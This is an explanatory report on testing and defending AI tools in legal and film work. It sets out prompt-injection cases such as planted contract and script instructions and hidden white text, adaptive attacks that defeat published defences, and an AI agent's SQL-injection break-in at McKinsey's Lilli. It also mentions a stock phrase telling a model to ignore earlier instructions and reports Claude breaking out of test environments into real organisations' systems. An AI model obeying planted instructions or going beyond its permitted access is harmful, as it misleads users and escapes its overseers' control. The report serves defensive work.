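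| Dependency scanner | A list of components and their versions | A match in a catalogue of published flaws | Outdated components |
| Secret scanner | Code, its history and other files | Known key formats and random-looking strings, often followed by a test call | Keys that somebody pasted into a file |
| LLM scanner | A model's replies to a library of attack prompts | A word pattern, or another model's judgement | Crude injections with an obvious effect |

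### Web application scanners

A web application scanner starts at a site's address, follows the links, enters test strings into the forms and compares the responses with its list of warning signs. It can easily detect a server that responds without a login, like the ComfyUI servers that Censys counted from outside.

A successful prompt injection seldom leaves a warning sign. For example, a location owner's lawyer could plant an instruction in a draft agreement that makes the contract-review tool reply that clause 14 needs attention and the rest is standard. The same reply could be correct for an honest draft. No rule that checks only the reply can tell the two cases apart, because the difference lies in what the tool would have written without the planted instruction. An injection that makes the tool print a chosen phrase is easier to spot, but a lawyer who wants a better contract has no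 reason to use one.

Scanners can also miss attacks whose effects are delayed. A scanner sends a request and examines the reply, but a planted document may do nothing until someone makes a particular request much later. The false quotation in Vincent AI had no effect until a user asked for a list of quotations. Some scanners revisit pages after submitting test strings, which catches a script stored in a comment box. To catch the false quotation, a scanner would also have had to send Vincent AI a request that triggered it.

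Web scanners can miss exposed keys because they don't read the files that contain them. Intruder, a security company, looked at how people typically use Nuclei, a scanner that runs ready-made checks. To find a leaked token for the code-hosting service GitLab, Nuclei requests the site's main address, searches the reply for the token's format and calls GitLab to see whether the token works. It never requests the site's JavaScript files, which hold the developer's own code and are among the most likely places for a token. Intruder built a method that reads those files, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that it found more than 42,000 exposed tokens, of 334 types, in 5 million applications. That is about one token for every 120 applications, although some applications probably held several.

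The clearest comparison of a web scanner with another tester on an AI tool involves Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal assistant. Lilli searches the firm's documents and answers questions for more than 43,000 employees. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how CodeWall's AI agent attacked Lilli in February 2026. The agent found the published list of Lilli's functions, 22 of which required no log-in. One of them saved users' searches in a database. The programmers had passed the text of each search as a parameter, the standard defense against SQL injection, but had inserted the names of the data fields directly into the SQL command. The agent saw those names in error messages and, after 15 more attempts, was receiving live data.

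CodeWall also ran ZAP, a free web scanner, against Lilli, and ZAP missed the flaw. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers had missed it for more than two years. McKinsey confirmed the flaw, fixed it within hours and said an investigation had found no evidence of access to client data. CodeWall sells a competing service and doesn't say how it configured ZAP, which finds more when given a list of functions to test. Still, web scanners are meant to find SQL injection flaws like this one.

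The same database held Lilli's system prompts, and the flaw let an attacker change them. The attacker could have altered the advice every consultant received without planting a document. A scan of Lilli's answers would have had no baseline to compare them with.

### Static code analysis

A static analyser reads a program's source code without running it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that Semgrep matches the code against written patterns, while CodeQL stores the program in a database and traces how data moves through it. The tracing starts at a source, such as text from a web form, and the analyser raises an alarm if that data can reach a sink, such as a command that runs code, without being cleaned first. The ComfyUI extension that ran the text in its hue box as Python is a clear example of this flaw.

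People have to list the sources and sinks in advance, and *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) notes that real projects often have inputs and outputs that nobody has listed. A list written for older software might well leave out a model's reply, because it comes from the company's supplier rather than a visitor. The analyser would then find nothing wrong with code that displays a reply containing a stranger's HTML. One extra rule could catch that fault, but no rule would catch an inflated script score, because the code that sends the script to the model and stores the answer is working correctly.

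*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested Semgrep's free edition on four web plug-ins, each with a known flaw. Semgrep missed all four flaws, though it reported 19 other issues in three of the plug-ins. An LLM reading the same code found three of the four, with a detection rate of up to 63%. Four flaws are a very small sample. Better rules might have found more, according to the paper, but a small supplier is likely to use the free ones.

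A law firm or production company usually can't run this kind of scan because the supplier keeps the code. It can only ask whether the supplier runs one, and whether the scan's rules treat model output as untrusted.

### Dependency scanners and packages of instructions

A dependency scanner checks the version of each component in a program against catalogues of published flaws. It reliably finds listed flaws, and would flag an old copy of ComfyUI or a vulnerable extension as soon as the catalogue had an entry. It can't help with Microsoft's Copilot, because the customer has no version number to look up. It also wouldn't have stopped the malicious ComfyUI extension that led to the Disney theft, because the extension presumably had no entry when the employee downloaded it.

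Package scanners are meant to fill this gap by examining a component's contents. Researchers have tested them on skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that extend an agent such as Claude Code. A colourist might install one that teaches the agent how to prepare shots for delivery. Unlike a virus, a malicious skill can do harm through ordinary sentences, as a doctored contract can.

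Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They generated most of the malicious ones and kept only those that misbehaved when an agent ran them in an isolated environment. These are some of their results:

| Tool | Type | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | Package scanner | 15.4% | 49 |
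| OSSGadget | Package scanner | 97.3% | 3,587 |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus service | 21.6% | 4 |
| Attention Tracker | Prompt-injection detector | 100% | 4,000 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Skill scanner, fixed rules only | 28.7% | 548 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Skill scanner, with an LLM | 98.4% | 937 |

Attention Tracker had a perfect detection rate only because it flagged every skill. Package scanners examine the code and injection detectors examine the text, but whether a skill is harmful often depends on how the two relate. Downloading a program is normal for a skill that installs software and suspicious for one that checks spelling. When the results of the two types of tool were combined, they either flagged most harmless skills or missed most malicious ones.

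A high detection rate against real attacks can also be misleading. VirusTotal detected 87.9% of 703 malicious skills collected from public sites, but most of those delivered ordinary malware, which it recognises well. It detected only three of the 33 that stole credentials.

In *SKILLSECURER*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test by checking whether each scanner points to the planted instruction itself. They used 180 injections generated by their own software and 165 from Skill-Inject, a benchmark made by others. They ran each scanner with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and, where possible, with only the scanner's fixed rules.

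| Scanner | Fixed rules, own set | Fixed rules, Skill-Inject | With an LLM, own set | With an LLM, Skill-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | 2% | 0.6% | 94% | 79% |
| Nvidia's SkillSpector | 25–26% | 30–32% | 99% | 99% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | – | – | 54–94% | 47–86% |
| SkillSecurer | – | – | 100% | 100% |

The figures are ranges because some findings were too vague to match to a particular instruction. Using its rules alone, Cisco's scanner found one injection in the Skill-Inject set, and only because the text contained a stock phrase telling the model to ignore earlier instructions. SkillSpector's rules flagged 80% of the same packages but identified the planted instruction in fewer than a third. A supplier could truthfully report the 80%, and a buyer would think the scanner had found the attacks.

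SkillSecurer's perfect scores probably overstate its accuracy a little. Mecca and colleagues chose Sonnet 5 because it did best on Skill-Inject, then reported its results on the same set. They made their own set by altering skills that SkillSecurer had already passed as clean. But the gap between fixed rules and an LLM is too wide for these choices to explain, and the LLM scan cost less than ten cents per package. It also created a lot of work. SkillSecurer flagged 45 of 130 skills thought to be harmless, and reviewers upheld 74 of its 87 findings as real weaknesses, apparently none of them deliberate.

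Neither study scanned scripts or contracts. An LLM would probably find planted instructions there more often than a list of phrases would, but contracts are full of legitimate commands, so false alarms could be a bigger problem. The LLM also has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can try prompt injection on the scanner itself.

### Secret scanners

A secret scanner searches files for strings that match a known key format or look random. Many scanners then make a test call to see whether the key works, which removes most false alarms and lets teams handle urgent cases first.

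That ranking has a drawback, because software can't test every key. For example, software outside a company's network can't test the password for a database inside it. GitGuardian calculates that a team that deals only with secrets confirmed by a test call misses 46% of the critical ones. The scanner has detected these secrets, but the team doesn't act on them and might believe it has finished.

Which files a scanner searches matters as much as the detection rules it uses. GitGuardian found that private code repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, and that leaks found only outside code, in tools such as Slack, are 13 percentage points more likely to be critical. A supplier's programmers are probably most careful with public code, so a clean scan of that code doesn't show that their private repositories and other tools are free of secrets.

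A scan of every file could have missed the Filevine token, which the server sent in a reply. Servers often request a fresh token from a service when they need one, so the token may not exist until a visitor's request arrives, and then only in memory and in the reply. To find it, a scanner would have to read network traffic, and somebody would first have to send the right request. Filevine's abandoned demonstration page never sent that request.

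Secret scanners also provide little information about what a key can do. For example, a rule that treated Google Maps API keys as harmless became wrong when some of them also gave access to Gemini.

### LLM scanners

An LLM scanner sends attack prompts to a model, and an evaluator marks each reply as a success or failure for the attacker. The evaluator may be another model or a fixed rule, such as a search for refusal words. The scanner then reports an attack success rate, which depends on both the evaluator and the model being tested.

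Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, tested four scanners on four models with about 5,000 prompts and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand. In the worst case, the evaluator of Garak, a scanner associated with Nvidia, was wrong about 37% of successful attacks. The mistakes were often crude. For example, one rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal when the model was offering to write unethical content. Language models used as evaluators also made mistakes. One classed a reply as a refusal although it also contained the forbidden advice.

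Suppose a scanner sends 100 attacks, 10 succeed, and it misses 37% of successful attacks. On average, its report would show 6.3 successes and count the other 3.7 as safe replies. If only one attack had succeeded, the chance of a clean report would be 37%. With three successes, it would be 0.37³, or about 5%, if the mistakes were independent. They usually aren't when the scanner judges replies by a fixed rule, because the rule fails on the same wording every time and could miss all ten successful attacks.

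False alarms can hide missed attacks. If the evaluator also marked 5% of the 90 failed attacks as successes, it would add 4.5 false successes to the 6.3 real ones it caught, for a total of 10.8. The reported success rate would be nearly right, but four in ten of the listed successes would be wrong and 3.7 real ones would be missing. Someone repairing the tool from that list would waste effort on attacks that never worked.

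The scanners that Brokman and colleagues tested are two years old, but a later study from the same company, Fujitsu, found that the problem persists. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of Garak's attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 replies. Garak's own evaluators, which mostly use fixed rules, and a general-purpose LLM both marked the replies. They disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories, and in six of those they disagreed on more than half. A separate model, acting as referee, agreed with Garak's evaluators 72% of the time and with the LLM 89%. The referee matched one researcher's labels on 93% of a sample of 200.

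Erez and colleagues conclude that a reported success rate can be off by up to 33% (meaning percentage points) either way. The true rate equals the reported rate minus the share of all replies that the evaluator wrongly marks as successes, plus the share it wrongly marks as failures. The two shares add up to the evaluator's total error, so the true rate can't differ from the reported one by more than that. With a total error of 33 points, a reported rate of 40% could stand for anything from 7% to 73%. This range applies to the LLM evaluator, the better of the two. The paper's accuracy figure for attacks that draw a model into controversial subjects would give a total error of about 40 points.

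Evaluators did better on prompt injection. For attacks hidden in material the model has to process, Garak's rules agreed with the referee 89% of the time, close to the LLM's 91%. This is probably because such test attacks usually try to make the model print a fixed phrase, which a rule can easily find. A planted sentence that raises a script's score from 6.5 to 7.5 leaves no such phrase. The good result therefore applies to a kind of attack that few writers or opposing lawyers would have reason to attempt.

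Switching to LLM evaluators in the few categories with the most to gain raised overall accuracy from 72% to 82% for an extra 15 cents a scan. Replacing every evaluator was slightly worse than replacing 17, because the fixed rules were better in some categories.

Another limit is that LLM scanners usually send their prompts straight to a model. A script-analysis tool adds a system prompt, an extraction program and perhaps a filter, and any of these can make an attack easier or harder. Some scanners can account for these additions. Giskard writes attacks from a description of the tool, and Microsoft's PyRIT can hold a long conversation and lets users rewrite the attacker's instructions. The more a tester adapts such a scanner, the more the scan resembles an active test.

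### AI agents as testers

An AI agent can choose its next step based on what it has just found, which a conventional scanner does only within narrow limits. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several agents test a university network of about 8,000 machines. The university already checked the network every month with Qualys, a commercial vulnerability scanner. The professionals still found 49 valid flaws, and each of them found at least one that gave control of a system. Some of these flaws may already have been on Qualys's list, awaiting repair.

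The best agent, built by the researchers, came second overall. Nine of its 11 findings were valid, whereas eight of the ten human testers submitted no false ones. Some versions of it cost $18 an hour, against about $60 for a professional. The other agents mostly reported the kinds of problems a scanner would find. The models are now several generations old, so current agents probably do better. The agents tested also struggled with graphical interfaces, which would matter when testing a color-grading program.

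Human testers also missed many flaws. The most productive found 13 of the 49, and most of the others were each found by only one or two people. One person's active test is therefore a poor benchmark for judging how complete a scanner's results are.

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral said that its agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through flaws in other companies' software. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages after Cathedral's human researchers had tried and failed for a few days. Playtech's *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk ar fi spart* reports Anthropic's account that Cathedral spent those days attacking Anthropic's software directly and then got in through a commercial application. The two attempts may therefore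 have had different targets, which would make them a poor comparison of agents and people. Playtech adds that the published details don't show how much the agents did without human help.

Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The route matters to a law firm because a thorough test of its AI assistant would miss a flaw in the personnel software on the same network, while an agent told to find any way in might find it.

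Agents that look for any way in can also break into systems outside the test. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its own models and found three incidents in which Claude left the test environment and broke into the real systems of three organisations. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes them to misconfigured test environments. Lin and colleagues had one person watching each agent, ready to stop it, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. A production whose suppliers share its network would need at least this much supervision.

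### How far the warning holds

Scanners catch most of the important faults involving exposed keys. They produced most of the large counts of leaked keys, and a production that has never scanned its code, shared folders and messages would probably learn more from a scan than from a first round of adversarial prompts. Scanners do miss tokens issued in a tool's replies. They also miss keys with more access than necessary, because they can confirm that a key works but not what the tool needs it for.

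A scanner's ability to detect prompt injection depends on whether the attacker hides the text. Software in Brazil's courts caught concealed instructions, but a scanner without an LLM would rarely catch an instruction written in visible black type.

The warning is strongest for manipulated output, because none of the five kinds of scanner routinely compares a tool's answer to a file with its answer to a clean copy of that file. Software could make that comparison, but someone would first have to supply the clean copy and decide how large a difference matters, which amounts to designing an active test.

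The word "typically" is harder to support. Published cases are a biased sample, because a supplier that catches a fault with a scanner fixes it quietly, while a security company that finds one by hand has a reason to write about it. Most published accounts also don't say whether anyone had run a scanner first. CodeWall's account does, but CodeWall competes with scanner vendors.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of scanners and human testers on tools for film production or legal work. The university study covered an ordinary network, the skills studies covered add-ons for agents, and Lilli, the closest to a legal research tool, is a single case. A fair comparison would plant known faults in a copy of a contract-review or script-analysis tool, including some that take effect only on a later request. Several scanners and several people would then test it separately, with the same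 hours and access, and the comparison would count both the faults they found and their false alarms.

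## Repairs, retests and industry security reviews

Suppose a tester reports that a stranger's email made the law firm's assistant disclose an actor's fee. The supplier could reword the system prompt or filter incoming mail, but both repairs rely on a model's judgement, which an attacker can try to influence. The firm could also cut off the assistant's access to other clients' files, or hold every reply that contains a sum of money until a lawyer approves it. An ordinary program enforces these rules, so the wording of an email can't change them.

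### Defences that rely on a model

Developers have several ways to keep untrusted text separate from their own instructions. Spotlighting puts special markers between trusted and untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the document, so the model reads the request last. Other developers train the model on examples of attacks or put a separate detector in front of it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users trying to get forbidden answers. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against fixed lists of known attacks or generic attack software. Nasr's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used attacks that adapted to the defences. A program proposed an attack, rewrote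 it based on the system's response and tried again. More than 500 people also competed to get past the defences by hand.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. On a benchmark of simulated office tasks, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
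|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Markers around text; a repeated request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request, and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

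These rates count the scenarios in which the attacker eventually found a working text, with plenty of computing power and, against the detectors, access to the detector's confidence score. They don't mean that 95 of every 100 doctored emails would work. A writer who submits one script to the makers of *The Ferry Office* gets one try and no feedback, so the rate for fixed attacks may be closer to that writer's chances, unless the writer can buy the same script-analysis tool and practise on it. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the study, and probably resist better.

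On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants succeeded in all of them, though the contestants' figure pools the efforts of hundreds of people.

Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because they stop crude attacks with few resources. But many successful attacks read like ordinary office policy, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also block genuine mail.

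Google takes a similar view of its own office software. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote in April that indirect injection cannot be fixed once and then left alone. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, generates variants of them, and retrains its filters and models. It then simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without the new defence. Gavish reports that attack success rates have fallen but gives no figures. He also says that Google rewards outsiders who find indirect injections. The person who kept quiet about the Google Translate fault may therefore have misread the rules, or the rules may be different for text that a user types.

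### Limiting what an injection can reach

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) assumes that some injections will succeed. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. The paper argues that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so its patterns restrict what each agent can do.

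The law firm could apply this by splitting its client-communication assistant in two. A model with no tools would read the email and could return only a choice from a fixed list, such as "asks for shooting dates". An ordinary program would then check that the sender belongs to the matter, fetch the dates and put them into a reply. A planted instruction could at worst make the model choose the wrong item. If the list has 16 items, an attacker controls only log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information per email, enough to send a stunt coordinator the wrong form but not to request the lead actor's fee. Any question not on the list would have to go to a lawyer, though, and clients often ask unusual questions.

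Less drastic limits also help. RAND, a research organisation, recommends restricting a model's access to networks, internal services and APIs. Gavish lists rules on which tools an assistant may use in sequence. For example, the firm's program could refuse to open any other client's file once the assistant has read a message from outside.

Human approval is the usual safeguard for the steps that remain. It works best when approval requests are rare and the program, rather than the model, writes the description of each action. A model that has followed an injected instruction could describe an email to a stranger as "reply to client". If the approval window shows the actual address, the attachments and any sums of money, the lawyer can check them.

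These measures don't protect the script ranking, but the company can rely less on the score. If the executive reads the top twenty scripts plus five chosen at random from the rest, a doctored script can still reach the top twenty, but a good script it displaces has some chance of being read. For contract review, a program can count the clauses in the draft and reject any report that skips one. This would catch a planted instruction to leave out the indemnity clause, but not one to call the clause standard.

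### Reading the page as a picture

Thomson Reuters, which makes the legal assistant CoCounsel, says it has already solved the problem of hidden text. According to the company's *When a filing says one thing to the judge*, CoCounsel runs imported Word and PDF files through optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies the letters in an image of the page, so white text, tiny type and other invisible formatting never reach the model.

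The reasoning is sound for the white text in Matthew Elliott's motion, since an image of white letters on white paper contains no letters. It is weaker for text that people can barely see and doesn't apply to text they can see clearly.

| Planted text | Does OCR remove it? |
|---|---|
| White type, hidden layers, text beyond the page edge, file properties | Yes |
| Very pale grey type | Depends on how far the program increases the contrast |
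| Black 3-point type in a footer | Depends on the resolution |
| Ordinary black type on page 90 of a schedule | No |

A point is 1/72 of an inch, so at 300 dots per inch the full height of 3-point type is 3/72 × 300 = 12.5 dots, and a lower-case letter is about six dots high. OCR programs usually struggle with letters that small. At 600 dots per inch the letter is about twelve dots high, which may be enough. One tool could therefore miss a footer that another passes to the model, while a person sees a smudge in both. Thomson Reuters gives no test results or resolution, and its claim covers imported files, so it is unclear what happens to pasted text and email.

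OCR also has a drawback in legal work. The same article recommends flagging hidden text, showing it and letting a person decide, but OCR alone drops the text without telling anyone. Dropping it protects the lawyer from the instruction, but the lawyer never learns that the other side planted it and so can't ask the court for a sanction. A tool that also extracts the stored text and compares the two versions would still protect the lawyer while preserving evidence of the hidden instruction.

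A buyer can check the claim in an afternoon by making four copies of a dummy contract, one for each row of the table, and planting a line with a different invented name in each. If the tool lists one of those names among the parties, it has read the planted line.

### Repairing outputs

The main repair for answers shown in a browser is encoding, which replaces characters that could start a command with codes that only display them. The browser then shows an attacker's HTML as text instead of running it. The program has to encode each piece of an answer before the browser receives it, because SearchLeak worked while Copilot was still writing its answer. vLex changed Vincent AI on PromptArmor's advice after the false log-in page.

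Output needs different handling for each destination. For example, if a prop's name begins with an equals sign, text that is harmless on a web page can become a formula when the script-analysis tool exports its breakdown to a spreadsheet.

Blocking all outside pictures and links, with no list of approved servers, closes the route that both Copilot attacks used. The law firm's replies don't need pictures and could link only to the firm's own site.

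A program can check the colour-grading assistant's offsets and refuse any beyond ±0.01 unless the colourist confirms. This would stop the −0.03 offset that hid the man behind the clerk, but not a smaller change repeated over several requests, so the program should compare each shot with the last approved grade.

### Repairing credentials

An API key should stay on the supplier's server, which should check who is making each request and send the browser only the result. Each tool and each production needs its own key, with the narrowest scope that works, a spending cap and an expiry date. The company can then cancel the key for *The Ferry Office* without interrupting subtitling for other productions. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a guide hosted by the Illinois lawyers' regulator, recommends a credential management system to limit and monitor the use of credentials.

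After a key leaks, its owner should cancel it before removing it from where it was exposed, because removal doesn't disable other people's copies. Most of the secrets leaked in 2022 still worked in 2026. If the service allows two active keys, the team can avoid an interruption by installing the new one before cancelling the old one. If someone is already using the stolen key, it is better to cancel it immediately, even though the tool will stop working.

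The owner then reads the service's log for calls made since the exposure began and checks everything the key could have changed, such as the Korean glossary. Finally, the owner removes the key from pages, shared files and old versions of the code.

### When a repair needs a new test

Retesting with the same doctored file shows only whether the repair stops that file. Testers also need to write new attacks designed to get past the repair, as Nasr's team did, and to run harmless documents through the tool, because a fix that makes the translator ignore commands might also make it delete harmless text such as the harbourmaster's line.

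The number of retest runs needed depends on how often the attack succeeded before the repair. In the invented test of the script-analysis tool, the hidden sentence succeeded in 6 of 30 runs. If the true rate were still 20% after the repair, the chance of 30 clean runs would be 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%, so 30 clean runs are good evidence that the repair helped. They don't show that it is complete, because the success rate could still be as high as 9.5%. The emailed fee leaked in only 1 of 60 runs. At that rate, an unrepaired assistant would pass 60 new runs 36% of the time, and the tester would need about 179 clean runs to have 95% confidence in an improvement. This is another reason to prefer repairs that can be checked without estimating a success rate. If the firm removes the assistant's access to the fee, the tester can check the limit with a few direct requests using the assistant's token.

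Changes that nobody thinks of as repairs can also undo a good result:

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The supplier switches to another model or version | Everything that relied on the model's resistance |
| The system prompt or a filter | The same tests, and harmless documents |
| The tool gains a connector, such as a calendar | The new input, and what the tool can now reach |
| A token gets a wider scope | The limits, with requests sent directly |
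| The program that extracts text from files | Whether hidden text reaches the model |
| A key, after a leak | Whether the old key fails and the new one is out of sight |

The model is the hardest of these to keep track of, because the supplier can change it overnight. The contract should require notice, ideally with a few weeks' access to the new version beforehand. The company can also run a small fixed set of dummy scripts every week and watch for shifts in the scores. A shift suggests a change, but steady scores don't rule one out. Limits enforced by an ordinary program still hold after the model changes, unless the supplier changed the program too.

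### The Motion Picture Association's controls

A small production company is more likely to see a security badge than a test report. In film and television, the badge is usually based on the Content Security Best Practices of the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body of the large US studios. Version 5.3 of the Best Practices added three controls on AI.

MPA control OR-5.0, as worded in Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) MPA Content Security Best Practices v5.3.1* (2026), requires a company to have a policy for managing the risks of AI tools, whether it built or licensed them. The company must also review its data sources before use and get the client's approval for each AI application. The client would be the studio, so this approval would give it a list of the tools in use and a chance to ask how they were tested.

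AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the other two controls in an article about its own products. It says TS-7.0 requires companies to scan pre-trained models and datasets for malicious content, and TS-7.1 requires them to configure AI applications securely, with access controls, logging and limits on where content can go. TS-7.0 would help against models that run malicious code when ComfyUI loads them. TS-7.1 comes closest to addressing prompt injection, because limits on where content can go would reduce what a compromised assistant could send out.

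Some older controls matter just as much. Under the same document, companies should keep user credentials in a secret vault and remove people's digital access when they leave, which would address the case of the post-production assistant who left a live key behind. According to AWS, TS-5.0 requires all changes to be approved and first tested outside the live system. A supplier that swapped its model without approval or testing would presumably be in breach, if a new model counts as a change.

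### What a shield certifies

The Trusted Partner Network (TPN), which the MPA owns, checks companies against these practices and awards shields. It introduced four tiers in September 2025, which TVBEurope's *TPN boosts content security with upgraded Shield tier system* lists:

| Shield | What the company has done |
|---|---|
| Blue | Published its own answers to a questionnaire |
| Silver | Completed an assessment and submitted a plan for repairs |
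| Gold | Completed every best-practice repair, which TPN reviewed |
| Gold Star | Also completed the additional recommendations, which TPN reviewed |

In a TPN assessment, an accredited assessor compares the company's answers with evidence, according to APEX's *TPN Enhances Shield Tier System to Strengthen Content Security*. TPN used to award Gold for what now earns Silver, and the old Golds remain valid until they expire. A buyer who sees a gold shield should ask when TPN awarded it, because an old one certifies only that the company had a plan.

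Gold Star sets a strict standard for AI. Beside OR-5.0, the framework document advises companies to use only internally managed and sandboxed LLMs, meaning models they run themselves in isolation. This appears to be one of the additional recommendations. Read literally, it would rule out any tool that sends scripts to an outside model. The localisation platform OOONA received a Gold Star in March 2026, according to 4RFV's *OOONA Awarded Top-Tier TPN Gold Star Shield* (2026). A production using such a platform would want to know where the platform's translation model runs.

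TPN's first STAR report, published in April 2026, drew on more than 1,000 assessments and found that 70% of the security gaps remained unresolved, according to Piracy Monitor's *MPA’s Trusted Partner Network identifies security risks*. The largest organisations took more than 230 days to close a gap, about three times as long as medium-sized ones. TPN's president, Terri Davies, said that 70% of members have revenue under $5 million and therefore no dedicated security team.

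Leaving 70% of gaps unresolved is bad, but timing explains part of that figure. If gaps appear at a steady rate and a company takes 230 days to close each one, then 230/365, or 63%, of the past year's gaps will be open at any time, even if the company eventually closes them all. Until September 2025, a company could also get the top shield without finishing its repairs.

More important for AI, most companies had basic policies but applied technical controls inconsistently from day to day, according to TV Technology's *MPA's Trusted Partner Network Issues Landmark Content Security Survey*. OR-5.0 calls for a policy, which companies already do well.

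### Which faults a review would reveal

A TPN assessment is most likely to reveal weaknesses that lead to exposed credentials. It covers access rights, the accounts of people who have left and password storage, and TPN has pointed to compromised credentials and missing multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity in addition to the password) in recent security alerts. But an assessor who checks that a company has a credential vault won't necessarily find a key that a developer pasted into a web page. Finding it takes a scan or an active test, and Davies, in *A Clearer Path to Stronger Security*, lists a lack of penetration testing among the most common gaps.

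A review can establish that someone considered the risk of prompt injection, that the tool has limits and that it keeps logs. None of the three AI controls, as these documents describe them, requires anyone to test the tool by planting an instruction in a script. A company could satisfy all three and still have a script-analysis tool that follows instructions hidden in white text. Its penetration test might include such an attack if the tester knew to try it.

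An assessor would probably miss manipulated output. Assessors examine policies, settings and evidence of past work, all of which would look normal even if a tool had inflated a score or softened a Korean threat.

### Lawyers' duties

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing professional duties on competence, confidentiality, communication, candour, supervision and fees to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and each state's own rules bind its lawyers. Under the opinion, lawyers need a client's informed consent before putting the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from its users, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter isn't enough. They should also read the tool's terms, or consult someone who has, and look into its security and what data it retains.

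Those duties partly overlap with a security review. If a lawyer had asked where a research tool stored client data and who could access it, that might have prompted Filevine's customer to ask about the demonstration site. The opinion doesn't require lawyers to run attacks, and reassuring answers from a supplier would probably be enough to comply with it.

Later rules have not clearly gone further on planted instructions. Connecticut's rules of June 2026, for example, did not directly cover Elliott's hidden text.

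The opinion advises that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, and that a lawyer reviewing many long contracts need not read them all if they have tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. This is sensible for documents that nobody has tampered with. Suppose a firm reads 20 location agreements by hand and finds that its contract-review tool summarised all 20 correctly. If none of them contained a planted instruction, the test doesn't show whether the tool would be accurate on a twenty-first, in which the property owner has hidden an instruction to describe the indemnity clause as standard. The firm could test for this by adding three drafts with planted instructions to the sample, which would take an extra hour.
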